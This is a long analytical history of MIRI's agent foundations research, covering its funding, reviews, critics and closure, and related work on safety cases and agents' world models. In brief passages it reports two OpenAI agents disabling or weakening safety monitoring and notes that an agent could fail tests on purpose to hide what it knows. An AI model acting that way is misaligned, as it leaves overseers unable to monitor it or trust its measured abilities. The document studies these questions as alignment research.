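MIRI chose to work on problems that no one could yet solve even by brute force. It compared this to mathematicians reducing a hard problem to a simpler one, as they did with Fermat's last theorem. It also pointed out that the founders of DeepMind had listed the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was ripe for work on general AI. The thesis had helped to show how, in principle, to solve any problem in which success can be scored.

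Chess engineers could start with a weak approximation of the ideal player and improve it, but most of MIRI's problems didn't allow this. Shannon's perfect player searches to the end of every game. An ordinary program can stop after three moves and estimate who is ahead, and it usually plays better if it searches four. A logical inductor has no equivalent of this shorter search. Its definition allows any prices for any finite number of days, so a version that stops early keeps none of the guarantees.

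Asking what would still be hard with a computer the size of Jupiter removes distractions when the goal is to make diamond, but it also shrinks any problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Two of the program's main problems, logical uncertainty and trust in smarter successors, are of this type. An agent with enough computing power could compute a digit of π instead of estimating it, and could run its successor's code instead of having to trust it. Researchers can't solve the ideal case of these problems first and add the limits later, as they usually would, because the limits are what cause the problems.

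### Searching for a definition

Few problems in agent foundations were stated precisely enough for researchers to know what would count as a solution, as mathematicians did with Fermat's last theorem during the more than 350 years it went unproved. MIRI warned that without a formal version of a problem, researchers may overlook holes in their reasoning, use the wrong tools, or be unable to tell when they are making progress. Logical counterfactuals are an extreme example. The commenter who thought programs too varied called these counterfactuals "nonexistent objects" and argued that even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress.

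In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) suggests that many people don't understand the field partly because it uses mathematical methods to pursue a scientific goal. Scientists look for theories that explain their observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not match anything real. Altair wants to understand real agents, but he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and he is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype.

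He argues that AI reverses the usual order of science. People already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms, and are trying to find out what phenomena follow from them. He thinks more data would not clear up his confusion, any more than it would settle a conjecture whose answer already follows from the axioms.

Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. He believes people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the nature of computation without inventing the transistor, if they had thought the world depended on it. Archimedes probably could not have, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. Altair thinks today's researchers have had enough experience of agents to be in a position like that of Babbage's contemporaries.

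A long anonymous reply objected that computation may be a rare exception, since plenty of intuitive ideas never get a neat definition. The critic added that people hear about the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful, but not about the far larger amount that didn't. The critic also asked how closely humans and current AI models resemble the agents of the theory, which researchers could test. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments like Galileo's and Einstein's had given science many of its basic concepts. The critic replied that scientists had kept those concepts only after checking them against observations.

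Researchers could check the theory of computation without experiments. In 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church published very different definitions of computability. Turing's used a machine with a tape, and Church's used rules for rewriting formulas. Turing soon proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions, which was good evidence that both men had found the right concept. Definitions of rational choice have not converged in this way. Agents that follow causal, evidential and functional decision theory do not all make the same choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma or the smoking lesion problem. A researcher who invents another theory therefore cannot use agreement with the existing ones as a sign of success.

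### Theorems that assume the hard part

When the definitions are unsettled, it is easy to move the difficult part of a problem into a theorem's assumptions. Demski and colleagues did this openly in their tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, where the agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that it believes those choices are good. Similarly, FDT agents receive a ready-made graph of logical dependence, and Nayebi's agents build corrigible successors because he defines the agents to do so.

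The assumptions of any theorem in some sense already contain its conclusion, so the important question is whether anyone can show that some system satisfies them. Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth condition looks close to assuming the answer when the players are all reasoning about one another. But the condition was exact, and reflective oracles later made it possible to meet it, although no computer can fully provide such an oracle. Demski and colleagues have no comparable construction for a bounded agent that rightly expects its later choices to be good.

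### What AI mathematicians change

AI systems have recently become very good at one part of this work, solving open mathematical problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months. In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model had tried about 4,000, and each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

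All of these problems came with a statement, and writing one can take real work. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom built an online list of problems left by Paul Erdős, he had to decide on the most sensible version of those that Erdős had worded ambiguously (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Proof-checking software can't make that decision. More than two in five of OpenAI's solutions came with a complete Lean proof, which settles whether the formal statement is true, but not whether it matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

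The AI results in agent foundations described so far come mainly from research on cooperation between programs, the branch with the most precisely stated problems. For example, AI agents wrote most of the Lean proof of bounded Löb's theorem. A model might well settle other precise questions, such as how long a proof search two FairBots need before they cooperate. The idea that cousin_it credited to Sonnet is harder to classify, because the method was new but the goal was already clear.

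A benchmark on decision theory separates questions that have agreed answers from those that don't. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) gave models 407 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. According to the research group Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, while random guessing would have scored 40%. Another 130 questions, including whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, don't count towards the score because they have no agreed answers. Researchers on FDT and UDT were trying to settle these unscored questions.

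Cooper and colleagues also had models rate 1,461 arguments against various positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Even the best models scored well below the level that the experts' agreement with each other suggests is possible. But scores on the combined index had risen steadily since late 2024, and the group loosely estimated that models would start to reach that level on rating arguments in about a year.

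Models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, asking which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Every other model scored within the range expected from chance. Models erred partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt well. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

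The benchmark covers experimental proposals, so it is only indirect evidence about theory. The experts' judgments are also an unreliable standard. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 77% when the study kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals far apart. Experts would probably agree even less about a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals, which might not lead to any result for years.

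Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the question. Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed machine learning problems in *TasteVal* and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. So the weakness *TASTE* revealed does not extend to all research judgement, and seems to lie mainly in deciding what is worth working on. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that models did not understand "why it is that we're doing what we're doing".

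Earlier in 2026, a researcher replying to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* reported much the same from daily use. Models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a dense proof, but for anything novel they were "almost always useless". He was still testing the newer Fable and Sol models, and he wrote before the results of October and November. Claude and GPT did generate more than 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians while Lionel Levine was writing *Math for AI safety*, but someone still has to decide which of them matter.

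Making proofs easier to produce should still speed up the search for definitions. Researchers in the program often discovered that a definition was wrong by deriving something absurd from it, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did when they found that their self-referential safety test approved every action. A researcher could now give a model a dozen candidate definitions and perhaps learn within a day which ones fail like that. Someone would still have to judge whether the remaining definitions describe the right thing. It would also become easier to prove theorems that rest on convenient assumptions. A model asked for a tiling theorem could assume that the agent's later choices are good, and Lean would accept the proof.

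## The dispute over whether the theory was needed

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation considering a large gift to MIRI, tried to find out how much progress the agent foundations program had made and whether its success would make AI safer.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. The selection favoured newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute, and because Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on the older papers. One result, logical induction, had not yet been written up, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei (now chief executive of Anthropic) reviewed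 the other four internally, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed them externally. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a restricted kind of self-trust into HOL, a system for checking proofs. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this. Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw the total output as comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

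Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI \$1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave \$500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations", partly because it wasn't sure of its verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining why AI might pursue the wrong goals, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

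MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about progress.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with much of the criticism. He found neither of the two published papers on logical uncertainty compelling on its own. One gave a method that respected logical relations, so that the probabilities of incompatible claims never added up to more than 1, and the other gave a method that learned from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The simple versions of the two methods did not work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The external reviewers had therefore judged the preparatory work without seeing the result, which weakens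 their verdict on progress.

It does less to weaken the verdict on relevance. One internal reviewer objected that a guarantee that a reasoner will eventually use certain kinds of pattern concerns its power, not its safety, since a system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. Another expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and never meet the Löbian obstacle. Soares answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. He added that diagonal arguments also apply to systems that aren't based on logic.

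He accepted that people would probably never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He thought the real disagreement between him and the advisers was over how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first more easily than the advisers believed.

### Dewey's odds

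Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, covering only the "highly reliable agent designs" part of the agenda and not corrigibility or value specification. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason. He also agreed that people might be unable to intervene once some systems were running, and that everyone should worry if nobody could describe such a system's operation well enough to justify confidence in it.

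But he put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI systems at only about 25%. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI was the closest thing to what MIRI wanted, and he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it inspiring. He thought that if such descriptions were going to fit advanced systems, some of them should already fit current ones.

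The theory also had few advocates among AI researchers, while MIRI's work on corrigibility and on learning human values had attracted several. Dewey knew that this sort of evidence can mislead, because philosophers had shown little interest in MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance. Given both doubts, he put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at 20% if they did little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, which lowered his final estimate to around 10%. He still thought this was high enough for MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, since hardly anybody else would do the work.

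Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programs that run past the end have been a major source of security holes ever since. He did not expect every flaw to cause a catastrophe, and thought a careful team was more likely to fail to build the system, or to see clearly that it was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

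The example from C supports Dewey about as well as Soares. The choice mattered for decades, but programmers learned how much it mattered from programs that failed, and it is not obvious that a theory of text would have warned them. The example's force depends on whether an advanced AI's failures would leave people time to learn in the same way.

### Whether there is a theory to find

In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned whether a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists, which he thought much of this work assumed. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. The momentum of any object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but an animal's fitness depends on countless details of its body and surroundings, and no short formula covers them. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. If so, researchers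 could find a good definition of rational action and still be unable to say much about any particular agent.

Mathematics can be useful even in a messy subject. Population geneticists can predict how fast a gene will spread if it gives its carriers 1% more offspring, without knowing how the gene has this effect, but they have to measure the 1% first. MIRI wanted a theory that would justify confidence in a machine before anyone could safely measure what it would do, so a theory that relied on measurement, as the geneticists' does, would not be enough.

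Christiano's approach to safety did not depend on finding a theory of either kind. He proposed training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, since even a vague one is enough to know that people don't want to be killed. Christiano thought a wide range of imperfect understandings would be good enough. A system with any of them would ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, and their corrections would gradually lead it to the correct understanding.

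Dewey found this persuasive, partly because it suited the methods AI researchers already used. He added that a system could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. But he acknowledged that learned reasoning might not be enough to align a system much more powerful than a human, and that some failures might never show up in weaker systems.

The difficult part is predicting how an AI will behave in situations people can't test from how it behaves in those they can. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) starts by making sure that an AI follows instructions on "safe inputs". He wants it to keep behaving well on "dangerous inputs", where it could go rogue and succeed. People can't learn how an AI behaves on dangerous inputs by trying them repeatedly, so they need some other argument that its good behavior will carry over. Soares thought this argument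 would need a theory of how the system reasons. Christiano thought the range of acceptable systems was wide enough that people could build one without such a theory.

### What trained networks settled

Ten years after the review, the most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the theory least likely to help. Developers did not need a theory of logical uncertainty or self-trust to build these systems.

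The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a related lesson in September in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalls that Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had convinced many readers, himself included, that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. Yet nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training process. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they can discuss nearly anything, just as computers can run programs that read their own code although no engineer had to add that ability. Aaronson also points out that the most famous uses of self-reference in mathematics prove that something can't be done.

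He writes about what intelligence requires and does not address what would justify trusting an intelligent system. Soares and Fallenstein wanted their theory mainly for aligning powerful AI rather than building it. The negative theorems also apply to a language model, however it acquired its abilities.

Deep learning's success is stronger evidence against Soares's hope that basic research would change which kind of AI came first. So far it also supports Dewey's doubt about the theory's applicability, since the theory has not become a usable description of neural networks.

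The evidence for Christiano's view is mixed. Training has produced assistants that usually do what people ask, but OpenAI could not fully explain why two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring. These incidents fit Dewey's expectation that informative failures would appear before systems became powerful enough to cause a disaster. They also fit Soares's picture of a team that can see something is wrong without understanding why.

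### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a given setting. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. If the method also worked for AI, developers might not need a theory of agents.

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, thinks the method doesn't carry over easily to highly capable AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that anyone who tries to apply it there immediately runs into the difficult scientific questions that agent foundations researchers study. The engineer must first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineer becomes responsible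 for things that nobody on the project controls. The engineer must also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, since no one can show that it is safe everywhere.

Both steps are manageable for a railway signal. They are harder for an agent that can write software, rent computers and start further agents. Its boundary might include the agents it starts, which don't exist when the engineer writes the safety case, and its operating conditions will depend partly on what it does. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty in the abstract with Emmy, an agent who has no fixed border with her world. The further agents also raise again the question of trusting successors.

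Long gives a good reason to think that the questions didn't arise only from MIRI's interest in logic, but this doesn't show that engineers need MIRI's kind of answer. For a system with a narrow job, a rough boundary and a strict limit on what the agent may start could be enough.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how one might argue that a trained system is safe. In debate, AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The safety case makes four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that this skill implies it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest while in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. Developers can test the claim about skill directly. The claim that skill implies honesty needs a theory of debate. The claim about lasting honesty has the role intended for a tiling theorem,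 but continued training is supposed to keep the system honest. The sketch presents unsolved problems that research would have to solve before the argument was compelling.

Some researchers doubt that any such argument can give strong assurance. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* expresses doubt that anyone can provide it for a system that wasn't designed to be verifiable. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, wants to design safety properties into systems from the start, because testing can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funding CoRe Safe AI, a center at Carnegie Mellon University for conceptual work that draws on current systems and tries to anticipate later ones.

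### What a capable agent must contain

A different kind of theory concerns what must be inside an agent, given what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The theorem does not assume that the agent is rational or that its designers gave it any particular structure, so it can apply to a trained network.

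They do assume a simple environment. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to any particular next state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent doesn't act at random. People can give it goals that are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of success on every one of these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

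The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and we tell a robot to push it 100 times, returning to it after each push. The robot must first predict how often the door will open, by turning left for "at most $k$ times" or right for "more than $k$ times", and it succeeds if its prediction comes true. We then ask what it would do for each value of $k$. If it turns right for every $k$ up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time. A competent robot has to switch near the true figure, because otherwise it would often pick the less likely prediction and fail.

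Write $\hat p$ for the estimate of $p$ recovered in this way. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 subgoals, the figure recovered for an event with a true probability of 50% is within 10 percentage points of the truth. With up to 10,001 subgoals, it is within 1 point. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error at 101 subgoals is more than six times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the conditions without knowing much about rare accidents.

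The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every such goal, yet the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which can control the temperature by reacting to the current reading, without predicting what will happen next.

Real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee useless. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

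Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem for this more realistic case. His agents may act at random and need to do well only on average over a specified set of test goals. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because an average shortfall of 2% leaves a possible error of at least 2 percentage points however long the goals are. With Richens and colleagues' assumption, long enough goals make the error as small as you like, even if the agent often fails.

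He also covers agents that can't see everything, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that looks the same whether or not it is locked. If the robot saw someone lock it, pushing will open it 10% of the time, and otherwise 90% of the time. A robot that always bets on the likelier outcome wins 90% of the time. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases has to bet the same way in both, so if they are equally common it wins only half the time, or 44% less often. A robot that does much better than that must therefore remember whether it saw someone lock the door.

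These bets reveal which outcome the robot thinks more likely, but not how likely, since it would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi shows that testers can find the probability by offering the robot a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds until the robot switches. Even exact probabilities don't settle everything. For example, knowing that each of two boxes contains a prize half the time doesn't tell us whether someone who opened the left box and found nothing would have won by opening the right one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the original theorem by showing that it holds even if the agent can handle only goals that offer two alternatives.

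One of Nayebi's results is relevant to Ngo's doubt. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than the tasks require, their memories must encode the same distinctions, in whatever form. Capable agents may therefore have more in common than the comparison with fitness suggests. But this similarity comes from the tasks, and agents with different tasks can differ, so the result is far from a single theory of rational action.

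Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a capable agent's model and use it to check plans in areas they don't understand. They caution that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and that the method may underestimate what a poorly performing agent knows. An agent that failed certain tasks on purpose could therefore appear to know less about them than it does. The testers also supply every goal in these experiments, so even a perfect copy of the agent's model would not show what the agent would do with that knowledge if it had its own goals.

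## Why a small group ended with partial results

A few people, most of them employed by MIRI or attending its workshops, produced most of the early results in agent foundations. MIRI began in 2000 but did little mathematics in its first dozen years. Until 2004 it consisted of Yudkowsky alone, and from about 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference. In November 2012 it brought four researchers together for a week as an experiment, and they found the core of the result on probabilities that refer to themselves.

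Encouraged by this, MIRI reorganised itself around mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained that groups at Oxford and Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige, and that mathematicians might work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. It had some evidence for the second point, because Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

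Small workshops cost only about \$5,000 each. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended the five that MIRI held that year. The longest, in April, lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five stayed throughout. The participants made progress on self-referring probabilities, cooperation between programs and parametric polymorphism. MIRI judged that it had published roughly as much research in 2013 as in all previous years combined. At the end of the year, it had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

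By autumn 2016, two years after the agenda came out, MIRI had seven research staff and seven research contractors, and hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 research staff. Soares had set a benchmark of a fully naturalised AIXI (one that is part of its own world) by 2020, which he called very ambitious.

But MIRI had already begun to divide its effort. In July 2016 it announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning. In 2017 it started a third line of work, which needed engineers as well as mathematicians. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described this work as a search for new foundations for optimisation, an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. MIRI published almost none of the details of this work, which it hoped would lead to systems that were easier to understand and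 direct.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Some of the staff left. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. It set out the new strategy in January 2024 and parted with the agent foundations team at the end of June.

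### What MIRI spent and what it published

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's tax filings. The totals below cover the whole organisation, including administration, outreach and research on other subjects.

| Years | Total spending | What is known of staffing | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | \$5.1 million | 1 staff researcher at the end of 2013; 7, plus 7 contractors, in autumn 2016 | Löbian obstacle, robust cooperation, corrigibility, reflective oracles, logical induction |
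| 2017–2020 | \$19.5 million | 2 research staff gained by late 2018, towards a goal of 10 in two years | Functional decision theory, *Embedded Agency*, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism |
| 2021–2024 | \$25.5 million | 32 employees of all kinds at the end of 2022 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

The 2022 headcount comes from Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, another summary of the filings. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant published in 2020, are a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. The boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation.

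MIRI (2024) reported that its yearly expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from \$5.4 million in 2022 to \$7.7 million in 2020. Its filings show almost the same amounts: \$6.05 million in 2019, \$7.72 million in 2020, \$6.81 million in 2021, \$5.33 million in 2022 and \$6.88 million in 2023. Part of the rise in 2020 paid for pandemic precautions and for moving staff out of Berkeley.

Nobody outside MIRI can tell how much of this went to agent foundations. It was at most the twelve-year total of about \$50 million, and probably well under half of that, because MIRI put most of its effort into other work from 2017. One sign of this is that MIRI's highest-paid employee from 2018 to 2021 was Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work in Haskell, the language in which MIRI was writing much of its new code.

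Most of the program's best-known theorems date from the four years when MIRI spent the least. Most of the later money paid for something other than theory, so the timing doesn't show that money was wasted on theory. The early theorems may also have been easier to find, since the people who proved them were the first to look at these problems.

### Running out of time

According to MIRI's announcement, it closed the team because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up and sponsored it, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. At the end of the year MIRI extended the judgement to the whole field, writing that research on making very advanced AI safe had gone "far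 too slowly to prevent disaster".

The record gives this some support. No one had produced a fully naturalised AIXI by the end of 2020, and in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter were still working out what goes wrong when AIXI is put inside its world. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AI would reach roughly human level, and their median answer was nine years away. The program had by then run for ten years without reaching its central solution, so the researchers had reason to doubt that they would reach it before then.

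Still, nobody knows how long the problems would take to solve, so the poll is evidence of the leaders' reasons rather than of how hard the mathematics is. Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with \$16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

A commenter on the announcement saw a contradiction in it, because MIRI was now asking governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The commenter argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so an organisation that wants one should pay for research on the problems people would need to solve during it. A successful pause would also remove the deadline that MIRI had given as its reason for losing interest.

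A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. The staff member thought it better that agent foundations work existed than not, but said that MIRI's leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. This answers the objection only by replacing the reason given in the announcement, which was the deadline. Low hope in a line of research can justify dropping it whether or not there is a deadline.

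Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted to use a pause differently. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent. The commenter had anticipated something like this and pointed out that even much more intelligent people would presumably want to inherit as much earlier work as possible, which seems right if that work is good.

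### Finding the people

MIRI had trouble finding researchers from the start. By the end of 2013 it had received 227 serious applications to its workshops. It had judged 60 applicants promising, with 47 applications still to assess, and 23 of the 60 had attended. It expected to hire two people from that year's workshops. Of the 35 researchers who took part, 15 had doctorates and only three were assistant professors or above. Almost all were under 30.

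Attending a workshop was often not enough preparation for the research. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said that people who had not followed the research for a long time found it hard to contribute, and needed better tutorials and more time to think. It also said the work was best done full time, and MIRI was then the only place offering such jobs. In 2018 Soares wrote that until recently MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a rather unusual "breed of mathematician". The engineering work was attractive partly because MIRI could use many more kinds of people for it. Even so, by late 2018 MIRI had added only two of the ten research staff it aimed to add in 2018 and 2019.

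A lack of money may have limited hiring early on, and in 2013 MIRI described itself as somewhat short of funds. But money can't have been the main limit by the end, because in 2021 MIRI received \$25.8 million in contributions, more than from 2013 to 2019 combined. The money came just after its leaders had lost confidence in their main research project.

MIRI partly caused its own shortage of people. Soares acknowledged that it had required new researchers to match its taste in research extremely closely. MIRI had also noticed that the people who contributed most had read Yudkowsky's essays, and it took this as a reason to publish them as a book for recruits. At the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy recorded, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he wanted the smartest people in the world working on the problems. Steinhardt replied that people have different relevant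 skills, and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work.

Soares's career suggests that MIRI could have gained more researchers by training them. In 2013 he worked through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses and learned enough mathematics to attend a workshop, and by 2015 he was running the organisation. One case doesn't prove much, but it fits MIRI's observation that newcomers mostly lacked preparation.

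It is less clear that a larger staff would have solved the central problem. Four people made the November 2012 breakthrough in a week. Eight people spent a week on related problems the following July and, by MIRI's account, made less progress per day than the April workshop had.

### Secrecy and divided effort

Abram Demski blames secrecy for some of the slowness. In August 2024, about a month after losing his job, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though he knew some people at MIRI disagreed. He had also never been clear about how the secret work was supposed to help. The idea was always that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he couldn't tell what.

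Under the policy he was describing, which dates from November 2018, MIRI kept most of its results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. One of Soares's reasons was that a theory that helped people align AI might also help them build it sooner, and it was hard to tell in advance which ideas would do so. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought for this reason, and reported that they could think more freely when their work was private. He also thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's long notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

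Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside criticism, and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the step seemed useful, if only because others would learn from its consequences.

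Much of the program's work is still private, so other researchers have learned less from it than one might have hoped. But secrecy probably does not fully explain the partial results. The program had not solved its central problem by 2016, when it was publishing freely, and MIRI kept releasing some theory after 2018, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism.

The group had long been slow to publish. Yudkowsky worked out an early version of his decision theory in about 2005, but nobody wrote it up in much detail until 2009. The 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researchers' time. MIRI then tried having Yudkowsky post rough notes on Facebook for others to turn into articles. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) belatedly announced a 2019 paper by Critch on his bounded version of Löb's theorem.

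In a 2018 footnote, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but that he was no longer putting much time into papers. The paper does not seem to have appeared, so other researchers have not been able to use the solution or check it for flaws. In 2024 Demski was still describing tiling as his main research program.

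It is easier to show that the group divided its effort than that secrecy harmed its work. Within two years of publishing its agenda, MIRI had committed half its time to another one, and by 2018 Soares himself was working mainly on the third. In the first half of 2024, Demski lost much of his research time to the discussions that ended in the team's closure. It is unclear how much more the group would have achieved if it had stuck to one agenda. The leaders moved on because they doubted the old work would be enough, so the split was partly a result of slow progress as well as a cause of it.

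### The distance from universities

MIRI tried to interest academics. Its 2013 workshops introduced many new researchers to the problems it was studying, but led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. Leading researchers most often complained to him that MIRI's papers were not formal enough, or were so unclear that understanding them took more effort than the researchers were willing to make. He found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that MIRI could present its research in ways that universities would accept.

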